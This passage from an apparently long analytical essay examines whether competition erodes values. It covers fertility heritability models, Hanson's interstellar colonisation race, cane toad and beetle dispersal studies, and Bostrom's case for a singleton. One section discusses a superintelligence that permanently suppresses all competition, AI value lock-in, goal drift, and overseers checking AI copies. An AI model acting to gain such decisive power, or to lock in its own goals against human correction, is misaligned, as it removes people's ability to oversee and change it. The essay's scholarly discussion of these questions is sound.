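Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average number of children in the family a child belongs to. The two differ because large families contain more children. If one family has one child and another has three, the average family has two children, but the average child belongs to a family with 2.5. The term h² is heritability, the share of the variation in fertility that is due to genetic differences. The model moves in five-year steps, and g is the number of steps in a generation.

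Collins and Page set g at 6 and h² at 0.3, the middle of the 0.2 to 0.4 range that twin and family studies tend to find in modern populations. Their median projection for world fertility at the end of the century was 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 in the original model. They projected a population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and put the chance that it would stop growing this century at less than 5%.

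The size of this rebound follows almost directly from Collins and Page's assumptions. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ exactly one more than f. In their model, fertility therefore tends to rise by 0.3/6, or 0.05 children, every five years in any country that has finished the move to small families, however low it starts. That doesn't match what has happened in developed countries over the past half century. Collins and Page warn that cultural or environmental changes could make fertility rise faster or slower than they projected.

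An earlier forecast of rising fertility has fared badly so far. Collins and Oliver Richards proposed, in a working paper quoted in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, that a then-recent rise in developed countries was the start of a broad increase to above-replacement levels. Spears and Geruso (2025) have since reported that most countries have birth rates below replacement, which is about two children per two adults. A process that works over generations could still reverse this, but other forces have clearly been stronger until now.

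Inheritance can also be too weak to make a population grow. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters stay in the group. Each woman then leaves 0.96 successors, so the group shrinks by 4% a generation unless outsiders join. If women outside the group have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters join it, the whole population still ends up shrinking by about 1.3% a generation, even though roughly three-quarters of it belongs to the high-fertility group.

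However, a group that has enough children can survive even if most of them abandon its way of life. Bostrom cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, a religious community whose women had nine children on average. At that rate, with half the children girls, a group would grow even if only 23% of its daughters kept its ways. But this growth depends on fertility staying high, and the trend is downward. In survey data from 48 mostly developing countries, fertility has fallen across generations in all but two. In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

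The economist Tom Vogl found in data from 40 developing countries that the link between the family sizes of parents and children strengthens as average fertility approaches replacement. This pushes fertility up, but hasn't been enough to stop its decline. Geruso and Spears (2023) report that population scientists expect the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today. Hanson points out in a later post, *How Long Will Population Fall?*, that the Collins and Page result assumes fertility soon stops falling near replacement. Other researchers think fertility could go much lower. Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, rejects the idea that it should settle at replacement.

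The human evidence therefore gives little support to a confident forecast that fertility will rebound. It is less reassuring about uploads, because a copy begins with the same memories and values as the original, while a daughter may want a very different life from her mother's. A high-fertility group can shrink when children leave it, but almost no copies would leave such a group at first, and a hundred generations of copying might take less time than one human childhood.

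### What could keep incomes up

Limits on copying would work if governments could enforce them. Hanson doubts that they could without a world government or strong international agreements, because some country would allow uploading, and people might make copies in secret. A reader of his dream time post replied that rulers would restrict reproduction wherever it caused them trouble, so some regions might be crowded and poor while others stayed rich. That could last only if the rich regions kept out people from the crowded ones.

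Families of copies could also limit their own numbers to keep their wages up, as a cartel limits production. Hanson expects some to do this. The limit would fail in any trade where another family was able and willing to do the same work for less.

Capital would protect its owners without raising anyone's wages. An upload who lived on investments and made no copies could stay rich indefinitely if property rights held, but if she divided her fortune equally among a million copies, each would have a millionth of it.

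Finally, minds might not want copies of themselves. Falling birth rates show that rich people often choose to have few children even when they could afford more. But a few willing uploads could fill the labour market with their copies. A mind's wishes would also matter only if it controlled its own files. Hanson worries about pirates who steal one copy of an upload and force millions more copies to work as slaves. Those copies would lower wages even if the original had never agreed to be copied.

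## The case that a space race would burn the cosmic commons

A limit on copying minds would be hard to enforce on Earth and much harder among the stars, where a message would take years to reach even the nearest neighbours. The cosmic commons is the matter and energy in the reachable universe that nobody owns yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a race to claim it and concluded that colonists at the front would put whatever they had into reaching the next star, because any who held back would fall behind.

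Hanson wanted to improve the search for aliens, which he thought relied too much on astronomers' hunches about society. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, had argued that only peaceful societies would last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy. Hanson replied with a selection argument that the colonists furthest out will be the ones who travel fastest, however peaceful civilisations are on average. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) restates the model for general readers and changes one of its main conclusions.

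### How colonies multiply

In the model, space is almost empty except for scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" is anything a colony sends out to start another colony. It lands at an oasis, builds up an economy there, and eventually launches seeds of its own. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis.

The average number of seeds from one colony that reach their destination is G, the growth factor:

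G = R / (C × A)

- R is the resources the colony has at launch, after paying for the launching equipment. It rises the longer the colony stays and grows.
- C is the cost of launching one more seed. Faster or tougher seeds cost more.
- A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the trip. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy the rest, so A rises with distance.

R divided by C is the number of seeds launched, and dividing that by A gives the number that arrive. A colony with a million units of resources and seeds that require 1,000 units each can launch 1,000. If one in a hundred survives the trip, ten arrive. Another colony may already have taken the oasis some of them reach, but at the very front nearly every oasis is still free.

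A generation lasts from one landing to the next, so it includes the years of growth at the oasis as well as the flight. If each flight covers distance x and each generation takes time T, the family of colonies advances at an average speed of x/T. Hanson's condition for the leading edge of the expanding wave is that x/T is as large as possible while G is at least 1.

### Why 999 seeds in 1,000 are lost

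Suppose every colony grows for 120 years and then launches 1,000 seeds at a tenth of the speed of light. Every four light years, nine-tenths of the seeds still flying are lost. The colonies differ only in how far they send their seeds.

| Length of flight | Seeds that arrive, on average | Years per generation | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 light years | 10 | 200 | 4.0% of light speed |
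| 12 light years | 1 | 240 | 5.0% of light speed |
| 16 light years | 0.1 | 280 | 5.7% of light speed |

Flights of 16 light years are the fastest, but colonies that rely on them die out, because a thousand would leave only a hundred successors, then ten, then one. Colonies that fly 8 light years can multiply tenfold each generation, but after 12,000 years they are 480 light years from home, while those that fly 12 light years have gone 600. By the time the slower colonists reach an oasis, somebody else has probably taken it. The leading edge therefore consists of colonies that fly 12 light years and lose 999 of the 1,000 seeds each one launches.

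The same reasoning holds for any numbers. If colonies at the front regularly had more than one surviving seed each, some could launch a little sooner or aim further and still replace themselves. Their descendants would become the new front. This continues until G falls to exactly 1, when no colony can go faster without its line dying out. Competition also removes any slack in colonies' choices of growing time, seed speed and seed toughness.

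Hanson points out that plants also leave one successor each on average. In a full meadow, they leave only one because there is no room for more. But the frontier has plenty of room, and a colony there could leave ten successors by going slower.

The waste comes from competition. In the example, racing colonies use 1,000 seeds for each oasis they settle, while cautious ones use 100. An owner without rivals could be even more careful and use what it saved for something else.

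Racing colonies would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it reduces A to its square root. A colony that had to launch 1,000 seeds for one survivor would then need only about 32, so each tougher seed would be worth up to about 32 times the resources of a plain one. This ratio grows with scale, and Hanson calculates that a million seeds that are twice as tough are worth as much as a trillion plain ones.

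Hanson concludes that colonists who wanted to stay competitive wouldn't leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had begun to slow. While a colony's growth rate is still rising, staying home another year lets it produce enough extra seeds to make up for the lost time.

### What the result depends on

Like any process of selection, the race depends on colonists differing from one another and on new colonies resembling the ones that launched them. If all the colonists wanted a slow expansion and kept their neighbours and descendants from wanting anything else, the expansion would be slow. Colonies would also never get faster over the generations if fast ones founded slow ones.

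The argument also requires that colonists be free to act on their differences. A government that could punish colonists many light years away could impose a speed limit, and colonists could then expand no faster than the law allowed.

The model also assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, and the case for waste depends on this assumption more than any other. If colonists could register a claim and rely on it, a claimant who arrived two centuries after a rival would still get the oasis, and would have no reason to launch 1,000 fragile seeds instead of a few slow, safe ones. Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially hard against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

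Selection also takes time. In the example, a wave that travels 1,000 light years goes through about 83 generations. If it ran into another civilisation's wave after ten generations, the front would still contain a mix of fast and slow colonies.

Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has roughly the same machines. If engines kept getting better, seeds launched later could overtake earlier ones, and an inventive colony far behind the front might win more oases than a reckless one near it. His 2008 essay is set a million years from now partly because he expects our descendants to have reached hard physical limits by then.

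Even if all these assumptions hold, the race selects for how colonists behave, so patient colonists who planned to make art a million years later might keep pace by racing as hard as anyone until then.

### What happens behind the front

Some colonies fall behind through bad luck. They find more of the oases ahead already occupied, so they stay longer at each stop and launch more seeds, which puts the next generation even further behind. If they have inherited the racers' preferences, they keep trying to catch up. They won't take on a slow project, such as collecting most of a star's light, because the benefits would come too late. Anyone left at an oasis after the main launch also wants to leave as soon as possible, at least if the launch has slowed growth there.

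In the 1998 version, the race therefore leaves huge regions almost deserted. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. The "burning" in his title means that the colonists use up whatever supports fast growth, while much of the starlight and matter remains.

Slower colonists might come later and use what the first wave had left. Hanson lists this possibility among the most serious gaps in his analysis. A second wave from the same starting point, travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach only about half the volume, because 0.79³ is about 0.49. Even so, a patient civilisation might get a great deal from a region the racers considered exhausted.

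Hanson also thought the model might explain why the sky looks empty. Astronomers had examined 230 nearby stars like the Sun and found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. That finding would fit a galaxy that racing colonists had already passed through, but it fits equally well if no colonists ever existed. Hanson agrees that nothing in the sky is puzzling if civilisations that spread are rare enough. The model could still be proved wrong, because it predicts fewer fast-growth resources nearby than natural processes would produce, some abandoned mines and launchers, and a wall of colonising activity at some distance.

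In the 2008 essay, Hanson revises his account of deserted regions. He argues that a family of colonies could leave a few people behind at distant oases with hardly any effect on its speed at the front. Those people could give up the race, develop their oasis and resettle the empty ones around it. He assumes that defending an established colony takes far fewer resources than invading it, so the first to settle could keep what they had. Regions far behind the front would then become "lively and full".

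The race has little influence on what these settlers are like, because leaving them behind puts racers at only a slight disadvantage. Hanson expects the settlers' way of life to depend on fairly arbitrary details of the racers' habits. If he is right, most of the colonised universe would end up occupied by people who were not racing, though they would all descend from racers and the best resources would be gone.

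Life at the front would be hard, with few resources for luxuries. Hanson thinks colonists could still find value and happiness in it, and says he is neither praising this future nor warning against it. He also expects some cooperation. Related colonies might form long "threads" that keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis, which would reduce some of the waste.

He is modest about the forecast, giving at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

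### Cane toads

Biologists have watched an observable analogue of an interstellar race, the spread of animals and plants into empty territory. If Hanson's mechanism is sound, types that travel unusually far should come to predominate at the front of an expanding population, even when travelling harms them.

Cane toads are the best-known case. People brought them to north-eastern Australia in 1935 to eat insects on sugar plantations. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. As the toads spread across the tropical north, the distance they moved rose from about 20 to 200 metres a day, and the front sped up from less than 15 kilometres a year to more than 50.

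The difference seems to be partly genetic. *The accelerating anuran* reports that toads from the front still moved differently from toads from long-settled areas when researchers raised both groups in captivity under standard conditions.

In the 2006 *Nature* study that made the toads' legs famous, Phillips and colleagues waited about 40 miles east of Darwin for the toads to arrive. According to Live Science, the first arrivals had legs up to 6% longer than average. But Hudson, Brown and Shine later measured more than 3,000 toads from 67 sites for *It is lonely at the front* (2016), and found that legs had become shorter relative to body size as the toads spread west, then longer again near the front. Males had the longest legs in areas that toads had occupied for decades. The tracking data are therefore better evidence of selection for travel than leg length is.

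In *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) explain how travel could spread through "spatial sorting", without helping toads to survive or breed. Slow toads never reach the front, so the fast ones there can mate only with each other. Some of their offspring are faster than either parent, and those offspring make up the next front. Shine and colleagues simulated a population in which travelling had no effect on the number of offspring. After 100 generations of expansion, genes for travelling were common at the front, but 500 generations in a range that wasn't expanding produced no such change.

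Hanson's argument has the same structure, since getting there first is what matters. Speed also seems to harm the toads. The features that help them travel cause spinal injuries, and the toads that travel furthest die at higher rates. According to the same paper, however, nobody had enough data to work out the full effect on survival and breeding.

But acceleration isn't inevitable. The toads that spread south along Australia's east coast never sped up, and their front advanced less than 10 kilometres a year, probably because nights there are too cold for them. Toads in Hawai'i have also stayed sedentary. The islands have little empty habitat left, and long journeys over dry volcanic ground are dangerous. Hanson's model assumes that good oases continue at a steady density in every direction, so it has no equivalent of the cold south.

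### Beetles and cress in the laboratory

A front can speed up for reasons other than evolution, so experimenters need a comparison population that spreads without evolving. Ochocki and Miller (2017) made one in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*. They connected 144 dishes of black-eyed peas in a row and released 50 bean beetles at one end. Each generation had two hours to walk from dish to dish before laying eggs.

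In nine of these invasions, the beetles bred wherever they ended up. In another nine, the experimenters mixed all the beetles together after every walk and put them back at random, keeping the number of males and females in each dish the same, so the beetles in the front dishes were no longer the ones that had walked furthest.

After ten generations, the undisturbed invasions had spread 8.9% further on average. Their speeds also had 41 times the variance, and the two slowest of all 18 invasions were undisturbed. One or two beetles often founded the population of a front dish, so luck strongly influenced which traits prevailed, and selection made fast fronts more likely without guaranteeing them.

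Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, ran a similar experiment with flour beetles in 60 rows of containers. After eight generations, the evolving populations were spreading 6% faster. When they weren't crowded, descendants of beetles at the front moved 92% more than descendants of beetles further back. But their populations grew 9.9% more slowly than the shuffled ones.

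The beetles that moved most were not the ones with the lowest growth, which suggests that the lower growth was not a trade-off for speed. The researchers suspect that harmful genes had become common by chance in the small groups at the front. Ochocki and Miller found no loss of reproduction in their bean beetles.

The experiment most like Hanson's model used thale cress, a small weed. Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, planted 14 genetic lines at one end of a row of pots. In the comparison rows, they replaced each generation of seedlings with random plants from the original mixture, so they could not evolve. With the pots side by side, the evolving plants spread 11% further in six generations, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.06). When the gaps between pots were 12 times the distance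 an average seed travels, the evolving plants spread three times as far as the others.

This matters for Hanson's argument because the gaps between stars are enormous. Thale cress also almost always fertilises itself, so each line produces near-perfect copies, much as a colony might copy a blueprint. The evolving plant populations differed less from one another than the comparison populations did, whereas the evolving beetle populations differed more. If colonies copy themselves faithfully, the fastest design may take over the front more predictably than the fastest beetles did.

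The gaps alone don't explain the result, since Hawai'i is patchy too and its toads never sped up. In the experiment, fertile soil always lay beyond the next gap. The more often seeds can cross space and find something useful, the more space resembles the experiment rather than Hawai'i.

### Where colonists differ from toads

The biological evidence supports Hanson's account of who ends up at a front, but it gives much weaker support to his account of waste. The researchers didn't measure how much of a habitat the pioneers used up, and toads still live in the parts of Queensland that they invaded decades ago. To conclude that fast pioneers would burn the commons, Hanson must also assume that seeds take a lot of resources to make, that most of them perish, and that colonists can't quickly reuse resources.

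The harms don't carry over easily to space colonists either. The toads' spinal injuries show that selection at a front can favour faster travel even when it damages health, but a colony that copied its members as software would avoid such injuries and could check the copies for errors. The studies also contain no example comparable to a colonist giving up music. That part of the argument assumes that anything that uses resources without adding speed will disappear from the front, which is less plausible the weaker the competition there. Toads also had room to become ten times faster, whereas colonists with the same mature technology, close to the same physical limits, might differ so little in speed that selection would have little effect.

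The largest difference from blind selection is that colonists can plan, which could make the race better or worse. Hanson notes that some colonists might want to win above all else and calculate the fastest strategy in advance. Given enough generations, one or two such colonists would be enough to take the race to the limit, and they would get there sooner than blind selection could.

But unlike toads, people can see the race coming and agree on rules before anyone leaves. Hanson thinks this opportunity would be temporary. While the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped expeditions to overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows, colonists with a long lead can stay out of reach. His 1998 model implies that serious racers would wait for that slowdown before leaving, so the rules would have to be in force before the race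 looked worth starting.

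## The case for a single protective authority

Rules for a space race would have to bind every group able to launch, including those that expected to win. Bostrom thinks the same is true of any attempt to stop competition from eroding values. He believes this requires a singleton, because any other kind of power can lose to a rival that ignores the rules.

### Two ways to steer selection

Bostrom sees two ways to protect eudaemonic agents. Society could stop agents who sacrifice everything for growth from appearing, or it could change conditions so that those agents no longer grow faster than everyone else.

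Bostrom rejects prevention as a main strategy. Uploads could avoid copying errors by checking each copy against the original several times before running it, but learning, enhancement and new ideas also change agents, in ways nobody could fully predict. Preventing every dangerous change might require a completely static society that banned experiments. Even that would come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves in large numbers and give up leisure to do better. Bostrom sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. He would use prevention only in clear cases, such as a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

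The second approach works because an agent's fitness depends on its surroundings, which include laws. A talented thief may grow rich in a country without courts and go to prison in one that has them. Bostrom thinks it misleading to call such policies help for the weak, since a society's rules partly determine who is strong. The rules needn't disadvantage every agent that lacks consciousness or a taste for play. Many such agents would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans, and only those that reduce the total room for eudaemonic life are a threat.

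Bostrom suggests that a singleton could enforce property rights, limit what non-eudaemonic entities may own, subsidise eudaemonic activities and forbid the creation of agents with psychopathic tendencies. He prefers taxing outsourcing to banning it. A ban would lose the output of every task that outsourced modules do best, while under a tax people would still outsource the tasks where the benefit is greatest.

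### A tax that cancels a growth advantage

Suppose two kinds of upload each own half the world's wealth. Outsourcers earn 5% a year on what they own and reinvest all of it. Eudaemonic minds earn only 4%, because they insist on doing some things themselves. They spend a quarter of that on music and parties, so their wealth grows by 3% a year. Without intervention, their share would fall from half to 1% in about 240 years.

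Now suppose the authorities take a fifth of the outsourcers' income and give it to the eudaemonic minds. The table shows one year for each $100 of wealth.

| | Outsourcers | Eudaemonic minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | $5 | $4 |
| Spent on music and parties | $0 | $1 |
| Tax or subsidy | −$1 | +$1 |
| Added to wealth | $4 | $4 |

Both groups now grow by 4% a year, so each keeps its half indefinitely. The right tax rate depends on how much each group owns. If eudaemonic minds had a fifth of the wealth, an 8% tax would be enough, because the taxable wealth would be four times the subsidised wealth. If they had nine-tenths, the rate would have to be 36%.

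The calculation assumes that tax collectors can tell the two groups apart. But any agent that passed their test would get the subsidy, so an unconscious agent could collect it by imitating a love of music, and imitators might multiply. Bostrom doesn't propose a test that would catch them. A tax on outsourcing would be easier to run, since the collectors would only have to track purchases.

### Why the tax fails in one country

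A hypothetical second country starts out as rich as the first but contains only outsourcers and has no such tax. It grows by 5% a year while the first grows by 4%. After 240 years it is ten times as rich as the first, and after 480 years it owns about 99% of their combined wealth.

The tax has worked as intended, and eudaemonic minds still own half of everything in their own country, but that country is now 1% of the world. Bostrom writes that selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", with countries competing instead of minds. A singleton would have no competitors at any level, so it could accept slower growth for the sake of music without falling behind.

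This central step in Bostrom's argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that protecting eudaemonic life lowers total output, though he allows that a local power could keep its policies if they happened to make it as productive as possible. The second is that a country with a tiny share of the world's wealth can't stay safe or persuade its rival to adopt the same tax. Strong defences or an enforceable treaty would make this assumption false.

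A singleton can also still face rivals from beyond its reach. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with observing that these problems return whenever civilisations from different planets meet. A civilisation that had given up growth for music might then face a rival that had not.

### Governments, alliances and moral codes

A singleton could be a democracy. Bostrom describes one whose goals are chosen by its inhabitants or their elected representatives. Many independent agents pursue their own aims inside it, as in a liberal state today. He also mentions a stable alliance of leading powers, and convergence, in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values.

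His strangest example is a moral code that tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Suppose following the code costs 2% of a person's income, while the preferential treatment is worth 10% if everybody follows the code and proportionally less if fewer do. When a tenth of the population follows it, a new member gains 1% and loses 2%. Once more than a fifth follow it, new members gain more than they lose, and the code could spread to everyone without a central government. But the first fifth would have to join at a loss, and followers would need a way to spot people who only pretended to comply.

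In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend from bands of foragers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions. Better surveillance and lie detection might help a singleton form, though cryptography could hinder a strongly centralised one. Assadi describes the same trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

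Assadi considers both consent and conquest as routes to a single authority. Existing global institutions mostly lack force of their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from those it finds trying to build weapons, but it can't compel them to stop. For conquest, his precedent is the industrial revolution, which took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%.

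That figure looks generous. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% of world output to about 76%. Even a larger lead might not be enough. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

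### Why a superintelligence might suit the role

Alexander thinks a machine could succeed where governments would not. Near the end of *Meditations on Moloch*, he considers a community that walls itself off, subordinates its economy to human interests and bans dangerous research. Because outsiders do none of this, the community must lose to them, copy them or spend more and more on its wall. He concludes that the only way out is a "Gardener" that has power over the entire universe and acts on human values.

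He expects AI to make such a Gardener possible. A machine that could design a smarter machine might start a cycle of improvement so fast that one system ended up far ahead of everyone else and could permanently suppress all competition. If that system shared human values, it would become the protective superintelligence he wants. He expects disaster if several systems reach that point together.

Alexander's plan therefore works only if one system pulls far ahead and its builders have given it the right values. Neither is assured. Assadi points out that several countries might go through such an acceleration at the same time or in quick succession, which would leave none with a decisive lead. Alexander himself names a superintelligence that pursues a random goal as one of the two futures he fears most.

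A machine might also interfere less in people's lives than officials do. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that people would barely notice in daily life. He thinks a singleton need not be rigid, unimaginative and eager to expand its powers like a large human bureaucracy. A superintelligence might encourage diversity among those it governs if that served its goals.

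The most distinctive argument for a machine is that it could remain stable over time. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could make an institution extraordinarily stable. Assadi, who cites the paper, explains that human institutions lack this stability because leaders die, their successors often disagree with them, and written laws get lost and never record everything their authors meant. An AI system need not age, and it could store a far more detailed account of what its founders valued, make many copies of it and protect the computers that hold them.

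Error correction can keep such a record accurate for a very long time. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance of an error at any given position before the next check. If the system keeps three copies and follows the majority, it gets that position wrong about three times in 10,000 checks. With eleven copies, the rate falls to about once in two billion. This works only if the copies fail independently, so a virus that altered all eleven would defeat it.

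*What is lock in* gives Riedel's definition, in which an AI singleton's values are "locked in" if they don't change over time. The lock-in is global if it covers all life that originates on Earth.

Preserving a record is easier than preserving a mind's goals. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, engineers could copy and check that file. In a system built from neural networks, the goals may be mixed up with everything else it has learned. Assadi notes that such a system might understand its own code no better than people understand their brains. Its understanding of "freedom" or "welfare" could change while the stored definition stayed the same.

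Assadi suggests that people might undo drift by resetting an AI to an earlier state. That would also erase what it had learned since, including things it might need to govern well. An earlier copy could instead review each change, much as Bostrom proposes that uploads appoint trusted overseers. But the earlier copy would have to judge a mind that knew more than it did, and might fail to tell a moral discovery from a fault.

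### One law across light years

A singleton that spread through space couldn't rely on police, because a colony could rebel centuries before help arrived. Bostrom regards this as a technical problem and proposes that the singleton send only colonists whose fundamental goals include obeying its basic laws. One of those laws would require them to ensure that their descendants shared this goal. Another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

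The chance that a new colony defects has to fall quickly, because an expanding civilisation founds more and more colonies. Suppose it founds one in the first generation, four in the second and n² in generation n, which is roughly the pattern for a sphere expanding at a steady speed. If one new colony in a million defects, the expected number of defections reaches one after 144 generations. But if the risk starts at one in a million and halves every generation, the chance that any colony ever defects is about 1 in 80,000.

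Technology can't improve forever, so later reductions in risk would have to come from more checking. If each check independently catches nine in ten defectors, every extra check cuts the remaining risk tenfold, although a flaw that no checker knew to look for would get past all of them.

The damage would depend on where the defection happened. A rebel colony deep in settled territory would be surrounded by loyal neighbours who already held the nearby stars. One at the leading edge would have empty space ahead of it, and its descendants could expand faster than the loyal colonies, which would keep to a speed limit. Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone wide colonisation until it had the technology to stay stable, although the delay would make some of the universe permanently unreachable.

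### When it would have to start, and how long it would have to last

An authority created too late might protect the wrong values. In the earlier example, a majority that enjoys itself grows 1% slower each generation than its rivals. It could easily pass a tax on them during the first hundred generations. By generation 690 it has shrunk to 9%, and a democratic singleton formed then would carry out its rivals' wishes.

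The opposite danger is creating the authority too early, before its founders know what they are choosing. Assadi says humanity would need to know a great deal about the long-run effects of its actions to choose its future, and he leaves open whether anyone could know that much. Bostrom's minimal singleton partly addresses this problem, because it could begin by preventing irreversible races and leave most questions about values for later. Its founders would still have to decide what it must prevent and who could change its instructions.

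Waiting might not prevent a singleton. In the war over resources that Bostrom imagines, advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. The winning alliance would have no external rivals, and it could become a singleton if it also kept its own members from overturning its constitution. Bostrom would rather create a singleton without the destruction of a war and the risk that it kills everyone.

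The authority would also have to last. Assadi points out that a world government could rule for a million years before breaking up into competing states, and that this would still be only a tiny fraction of the time left before Earth stops supporting life. In the tax example, eudaemonic minds would fall from half of all wealth to 1% about 240 years after the tax ended, whether the tax had lasted ten years or a million. A temporary authority would do lasting good only if it left behind something that could take its place, such as defences that no attacker could overcome.

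### Tyranny and stagnation

An authority strong enough to end competition permanently could also become a permanent and oppressive global regime. Bostrom concedes that this risk is a possible disadvantage of creating a singleton.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom explains that a bad singleton would face none of the outside pressures that bad states face today. People can leave a bad state, other states can overtake or invade it, its reformers can point to better-run countries, and foreign inventions make their way in. Surveillance and mind control might also let a singleton suppress every internal challenge. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a passage quoted by Assadi, adds that a world dictatorship could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its rulers could hold on to power by avoiding all change, which is a much easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten them.

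Bostrom replies that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies, so that people could compare them and learn from the better ones. This would help a well-meaning authority notice its mistakes, but a malicious one could abolish the variety. His suggestion that a singleton might interfere very little has the same weakness. It would need enormous power to stop every possible rival, and only its own values or constitution would keep it from using that power for other things. And if its laws were bad, colonists designed to obey them wouldn't want to change them.

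His better reply is that a world without a planned singleton isn't safe from tyranny either. A single state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. A singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally. This reply is stronger the more likely such a lead is. A singleton with broad consent could be the safer choice if one group would soon dominate anyway, but it creates the danger of world tyranny if power would otherwise stay divided.

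Even a well-meaning authority might decay. In *Earth a status report*, a reply to Alexander's essay, Hanson argues that competition at the largest scales is the only robust remedy found so far for the tendency of large systems to rot. Assadi cites him on the same problem in ageing organisms, legal systems, software and firms. When a company rots, it goes bankrupt and a healthier one takes its customers, but a singleton would have no competitor to replace it. Hanson also suspects that central rulers would be reluctant to let people settle distant places that were harder to control, so they might give up much of the universe to keep their authority.

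A singleton could allow plenty of competition below the top level. Assadi notes that businesses could still compete for customers and politicians for votes in a future that humanity had chosen, as long as somebody had set up the competition for a purpose. That would press firms and elected officials to perform well, but it wouldn't replace the body that enforced the basic rules. Departments inside that body might also compete for budgets and staff, and the ones that grew would not necessarily be the ones that did their jobs best.

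Bostrom thinks a singleton could permit experiments and step in later if one turned malignant, so it wouldn't have to stop society from changing. But it would need to recognise the danger in time. A fast-growing type is easiest to stop while it is still rare, which is also when few people see a reason to stop it.

### Whether it is worth trying

Assadi measures the tractability of value erosion by how much the best achievable effort would reduce its probability, and he suspects the reduction would be small. People who fear erosion because they believe leaders have little power over the course of history should also doubt their own power to change it.

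The past isn't a decisive guide, because new technology might give people powers their ancestors lacked. Assadi himself says that the technology for a world government able to solve global problems did not exist for most of human history.

Assadi also warns that the remedy could increase other risks. Suppose an effort to build a world government cut the chance of value erosion from 30% to 28% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 3% to 6%. If the two outcomes were equally bad and didn't overlap, the effort would make a catastrophe more likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. A world government would also have other benefits, and Assadi mentions that it could reduce the risks from dangerous inventions.

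Bostrom separates the question of policy from his main argument. Someone could agree that only a singleton would stop value erosion and still oppose building one now. Assadi advises careful thought before anyone tries to create a world government, and suggests that promoting coordination among several powers may be more promising.

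## The case for agreements and strong defences instead of a single authority

Bostrom holds that only a singleton could stop competition from eroding values. Assadi describes three conditions, any of which might be enough:

- A world government could ban practices that bring military or economic advantage but that almost nobody wants to see spread.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let many independent powers hold one another to the same ban.
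- A strong defensive advantage could let each community live as it liked, because no rival could conquer it.

The line between a government and an agreement is blurry. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. An agreement doesn't have to give anyone the future they most wanted. Assadi counts a compromise as a chosen future if the dominant powers could have agreed to it beforehand.

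### The chance that all three will be missing

Assadi uses these conditions to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each of these probabilities is 60%, their product is 21.6%. A 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first would lower this to about 19%.

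The later probabilities are conditional because the same cause can block several remedies. For example, distrust that keeps countries from forming a world government may also keep them from signing treaties.

The 22% is a lower bound because a world government could exist and still fail to steer the future. But the formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are missing. Someone who thinks it only 50% likely in that case would get 11% instead.

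Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence, though he doesn't argue for any particular estimate. To get the product below 1%, someone would have to be 99% sure that one condition fails, or nearly 80% sure that each in turn fails.

### Agreements that work without a ruler

Hardin thought that only the state could save a commons, either by managing it or by enforcing private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had preserved theirs without either. Assadi retells her account of Alanya, a Turkish fishing town. In the 1970s, its fishers agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting spots and then moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers did all the monitoring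 and enforcement themselves.

The rotation probably made this easier. Anyone who took a good spot out of turn would block the fisher whose turn it was, who would notice at once and have good reason to object. By contrast, one polluter on Alexander's lake costs each neighbour only $1 a month, so each has little reason to object.

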